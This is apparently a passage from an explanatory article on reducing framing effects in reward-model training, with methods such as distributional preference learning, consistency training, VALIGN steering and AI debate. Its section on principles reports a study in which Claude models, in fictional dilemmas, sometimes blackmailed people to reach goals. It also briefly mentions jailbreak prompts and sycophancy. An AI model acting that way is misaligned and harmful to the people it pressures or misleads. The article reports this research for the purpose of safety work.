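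### Learning a distribution of values

Distributional preference learning, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, keeps the usual comparisons but changes the reward model. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean value μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a bell curve of values across hidden contexts. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

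where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. When an annotator chooses A, the loss is −log P(A preferred to B), and training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the total loss as small as possible. A second version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several evenly spaced values.

The method also yields a measure of how much hidden context affects a dataset:

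r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers).

If the means of different answers have a variance of 4 and the average variance within an answer is 1, r² is 0.8. In the model, the other 20 percent of the variation comes from hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r² for the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness judgments.

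| Training data | r², bell-curve version | r², evenly spaced values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected that the combined data mixed two standards. But a single r² value is hard to interpret on its own, because 0.53 indicates mixed data in one version and a single standard in the other. To look for framing effects, a developer could train a separate model on the data from each wording and another on the combined data with the wording removed, then check whether r² is lower for the combined data.

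The spread of an answer's possible scores can also be used to make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each answer by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution instead of its mean. In the version with evenly spaced values, the share of jailbreak prompts for which the harmful answer scored higher fell from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions stayed at 66.2 percent. In the bell-curve version, the share fell from 30.5 to 20.3 percent, and accuracy dropped by two points.

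Framing effects are harder to detect this way than a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. If the prompt contains the wording, the model can learn different means for the surcharge and the discount without widening either distribution. If the record leaves the wording out, the frame widens the distributions, but so do disagreement between annotators and carelessness. A wide distribution is therefore a reason for the developer to investigate, but it doesn't show which of these is responsible.

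With only two answers, the model can't estimate the spread. If annotators see the two car wordings equally often, 43.5 percent choose "acceptable". The formula fits this exactly whenever the difference in means is about −0.16 times the combined standard deviation √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²), so a difference of −0.16 with a combined standard deviation of 1 fits as well as −1.6 with 10. Comparisons with other answers can help, but the formula also assumes that the values of the two answers vary independently, whereas a change of wording shifts both at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distribution.

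Caution could also favor a third, noncommittal answer if both verdicts on the dealer have a wide spread. Such an answer is sensible if the user has left out an important fact, but is otherwise evasive.

### Training for consistency

Consistency training penalises a model for responding differently to inputs that ought to get the same response. For a reward model, let g₁ be the score of "acceptable" minus the score of "unfair" under the surcharge wording, and g₂ the same gap under the discount wording. The developer adds

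λ(g₁ − g₂)²

to the usual loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

There is some evidence that training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores makes them more robust. In reWordBench, this roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult part of the test. In a related Google DeepMind paper, listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Irpan and colleagues train a model to respond to a prompt with misleading text added as it would to the original prompt. This consistency training is meant to reduce jailbreaks and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

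For sycophancy, the original prompt is an obvious standard. If a user asks a factual question and adds that they're sure of the wrong answer, the model should respond as if they hadn't added it. The car pair has no such neutral version. If the developer treats the surcharge wording as the original, the model will learn to call both increases unfair, and if the developer treats the discount wording as the original, it will learn to accept both.

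Using the penalty with both sets of labels avoids this choice, but the verdict then depends on how common each wording is in the data. With a very strong penalty, the model learns the same gap for both prompts, which is the gap it would learn if the record left the wording out. For the car, that gap is about −0.26 if the two wordings are equally common and +0.09 if only a fifth of the questions use the surcharge wording. Consistency training is therefore most useful after a developer has settled on a verdict, to make it hold under wordings that annotators never saw. It can do harm if the "paraphrases" differ in a fact that matters, such as whether the dealer had promised to hold its price.

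### Changing the model's internal state

Hwang and colleagues reduced framing effects in finished models without retraining them. Their method, VALIGN, changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model at a given layer. It has three parts:

1. A written instruction tells the model to step back from how a situation is presented and let its core values guide its judgment.
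2. The researchers ask the model what values it bases decisions on and record its hidden state as a direction, w. When the model later makes a decision, they add a multiple of w to its hidden state.
3. They compare hidden states for plain descriptions with those for descriptions that stress a time horizon or use more or less vivid language. The four main directions of difference, v₁ to v₄, represent sensitivity to those frames, and the method removes them.

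If h is the original hidden state and α the strength of the push towards w, the new state is

h′ = (h + αw) − Σ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ.

The table shows the average percentage of decisions that changed when the description changed. It also includes a simpler remedy, an instruction to evaluate the case objectively.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction to be objective | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
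| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 21.9 | 52.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3 | 53.1 | 21.1 |

A simple instruction to ignore framing made the model's decisions change much more often, about as often as if it had tossed a coin. Asking the model to reason before deciding also made its decisions change more often. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a developer shouldn't assume that telling a model to ignore framing will work.

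VALIGN helped in every case, though much less for Mistral than for Llama. With VALIGN, value-laden descriptions still changed about 32 percent of Mistral's and Qwen's decisions, compared with about 21 percent for neutral paraphrases without it. VALIGN's parts also seem to depend on one another. Without the third part, changes in time horizon altered 45.6 percent of Llama's decisions, more than the 30.2 percent with no remedy.

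A version of VALIGN for prices would need new directions, calculated from pairs such as surcharges and discounts. If those pairs also differed in the car's earlier price, the method might remove the model's sensitivity to past prices as well as to wording. VALIGN also steers a model towards its own stated values, so a model with bad values could become more consistently wrong.

### Principles and their reference points

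A developer could also give the system a written principle and the reasons for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that reasons can matter more than examples of good behaviour. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal unethically, for example by blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to act unethically in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent.

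In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with Claude's constitution. This dataset matched the best result from the direct examples with one twenty-eighth as much text. Much of its benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

For prices, this suggests training on explanations that mention what buyers paid before, what they had been told and who gains, in a wide range of cases. A system would probably learn less from labels for the car pair alone. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios resembling their test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Similarly, a system trained on the car pair could pass the car test and still react to the words "bonus" and "wage".

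Training a model on reasons doesn't guarantee that it will learn broadly either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, for the model it tested, training on documents about well-behaved AI before post-training made no substantial difference to results on realistic chat and agent tests. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results may both be right, since the models, documents and tests all differed. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that learns a principle about prices will apply it to wages. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, to anticipate how training will shape alignment.

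Kutasov and colleagues also knew which behaviour they wanted, since nobody thinks that Claude should blackmail people. People disagree about fair prices, so whoever writes a principle about them has to settle that dispute first. "Do not exploit shortages" doesn't settle it, because someone applying it to the dealer still has to choose a reference point. If exploiting means charging more than buyers have recently paid, both the surcharge and the end of the discount count, but only the surcharge does if it means charging more than the list price.

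California's law against price gouging addresses the same problem. It generally forbids sellers to charge more than 10 percent above their price just before an emergency, but if an item was on sale at the time, the seller may calculate the increase from its usual price. Suppose a heater normally costs $100, is on sale for $85 when an emergency begins, and then sells for $105. That is 24 percent above the sale price but only 5 percent above the usual price, so the law allows it.

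A principle that specifies its reference point, such as the average price paid over the past 90 days, can make the verdict independent of the seller's wording. People may disagree with the choice of 90 days, but they can see it and argue about it. Other principles, such as "Nobody should go without heat because of the price", need no reference price because they depend only on what happens to buyers. That principle would treat both versions of the car pair alike, but it also wouldn't rule out breaking a promise if everyone stayed warm.

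### Deliberation and debate

Discussion can weaken framing effects if it introduces people to the opposite frame. In experiments that included the disease problem, James Druckman (2004) found that the effects shrank or disappeared when people also read the opposite frame or talked with people who had read it. Discussion among people who had all read the same frame reduced the effects less. A developer who wants annotators to deliberate about the dealer should therefore mix those who read about a surcharge with those who read about a discount. A confident speaker could still sway a group, so the developer should rely on a verdict only if several groups reach it.

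In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Each has an incentive to point out what the other leaves out. Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on questions about a text that the judges couldn't see. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. Those questions had correct answers that the debaters could support with quotations, but in a debate about the dealer, both sides could state every fact accurately and the judge might just prefer the better phrasing. Swapping the speaking order and the systems' sides would show how much the verdict depends on presentation.

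### A protocol for one item

The steps below combine several of these methods in the car example. They are for a developer who wants the verdict people reach after seeing both descriptions. The panel size is illustrative.

1. Write down the facts. For six months, the dealer sold the car for $19,800, which was $200 below the list price. There is now a two-month wait, and the dealer charges the list price of $20,000. Its costs haven't changed, and it never told buyers how long the lower price would last.
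2. Write two wordings that both state all of these facts. One calls the change "a $200 price increase" and the other "the end of a $200 discount". Two people who didn't write them check that neither adds or omits anything.
3. Ask twelve annotators for a verdict, six on each wording, and store the wording with each answer.
4. A week later, ask half of each group about the same wording again and the other half about the other wording.
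5. Show all twelve both wordings on one screen, varying which comes first. They answer "acceptable", "unfair" or "I can't give one verdict", and note any missing fact that would change their answer.
6. If at least ten agree on a verdict, attach the result to both wordings. For example, if ten choose "acceptable" and two choose "unfair", the reward model trains towards a share of 10/12 for both prompts, a score gap of about 1.6. If several annotators name the same missing fact, add it and treat the case as a new item. Otherwise, assign no verdict and train the system to explain what the answer depends on.

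The protocol takes 36 annotations per item, compared with 5 for an ordinary panel of five. Using it for one item in twenty raises the average to (19 × 5 + 36) / 20 = 6.55 annotations per item, an increase of 31 percent. Annotation time would rise by more than that, because reading two descriptions and naming missing facts takes longer than a single click.

Six people per wording are far too few to measure the framing effect for one car. If the true gap were 29 points, the 95 percent interval would extend about 54 points either side of the estimate. With fifty similar items, the interval for the average gap would extend about 8 points either side, or somewhat further if the same annotators judged many of the items. A developer could then use the average gap to decide whether ordinary labels for the remaining items are safe to use.

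If ten of twelve annotators must agree, any verdict needs support from at least four of the six people who started from each wording. Annotators choosing between the two verdicts at random would reach that threshold only about 4 percent of the time. But if 70 percent of people would accept the increase after seeing both descriptions, a panel would settle on "acceptable" only about a quarter of the time, so many contested cases would end without a verdict.
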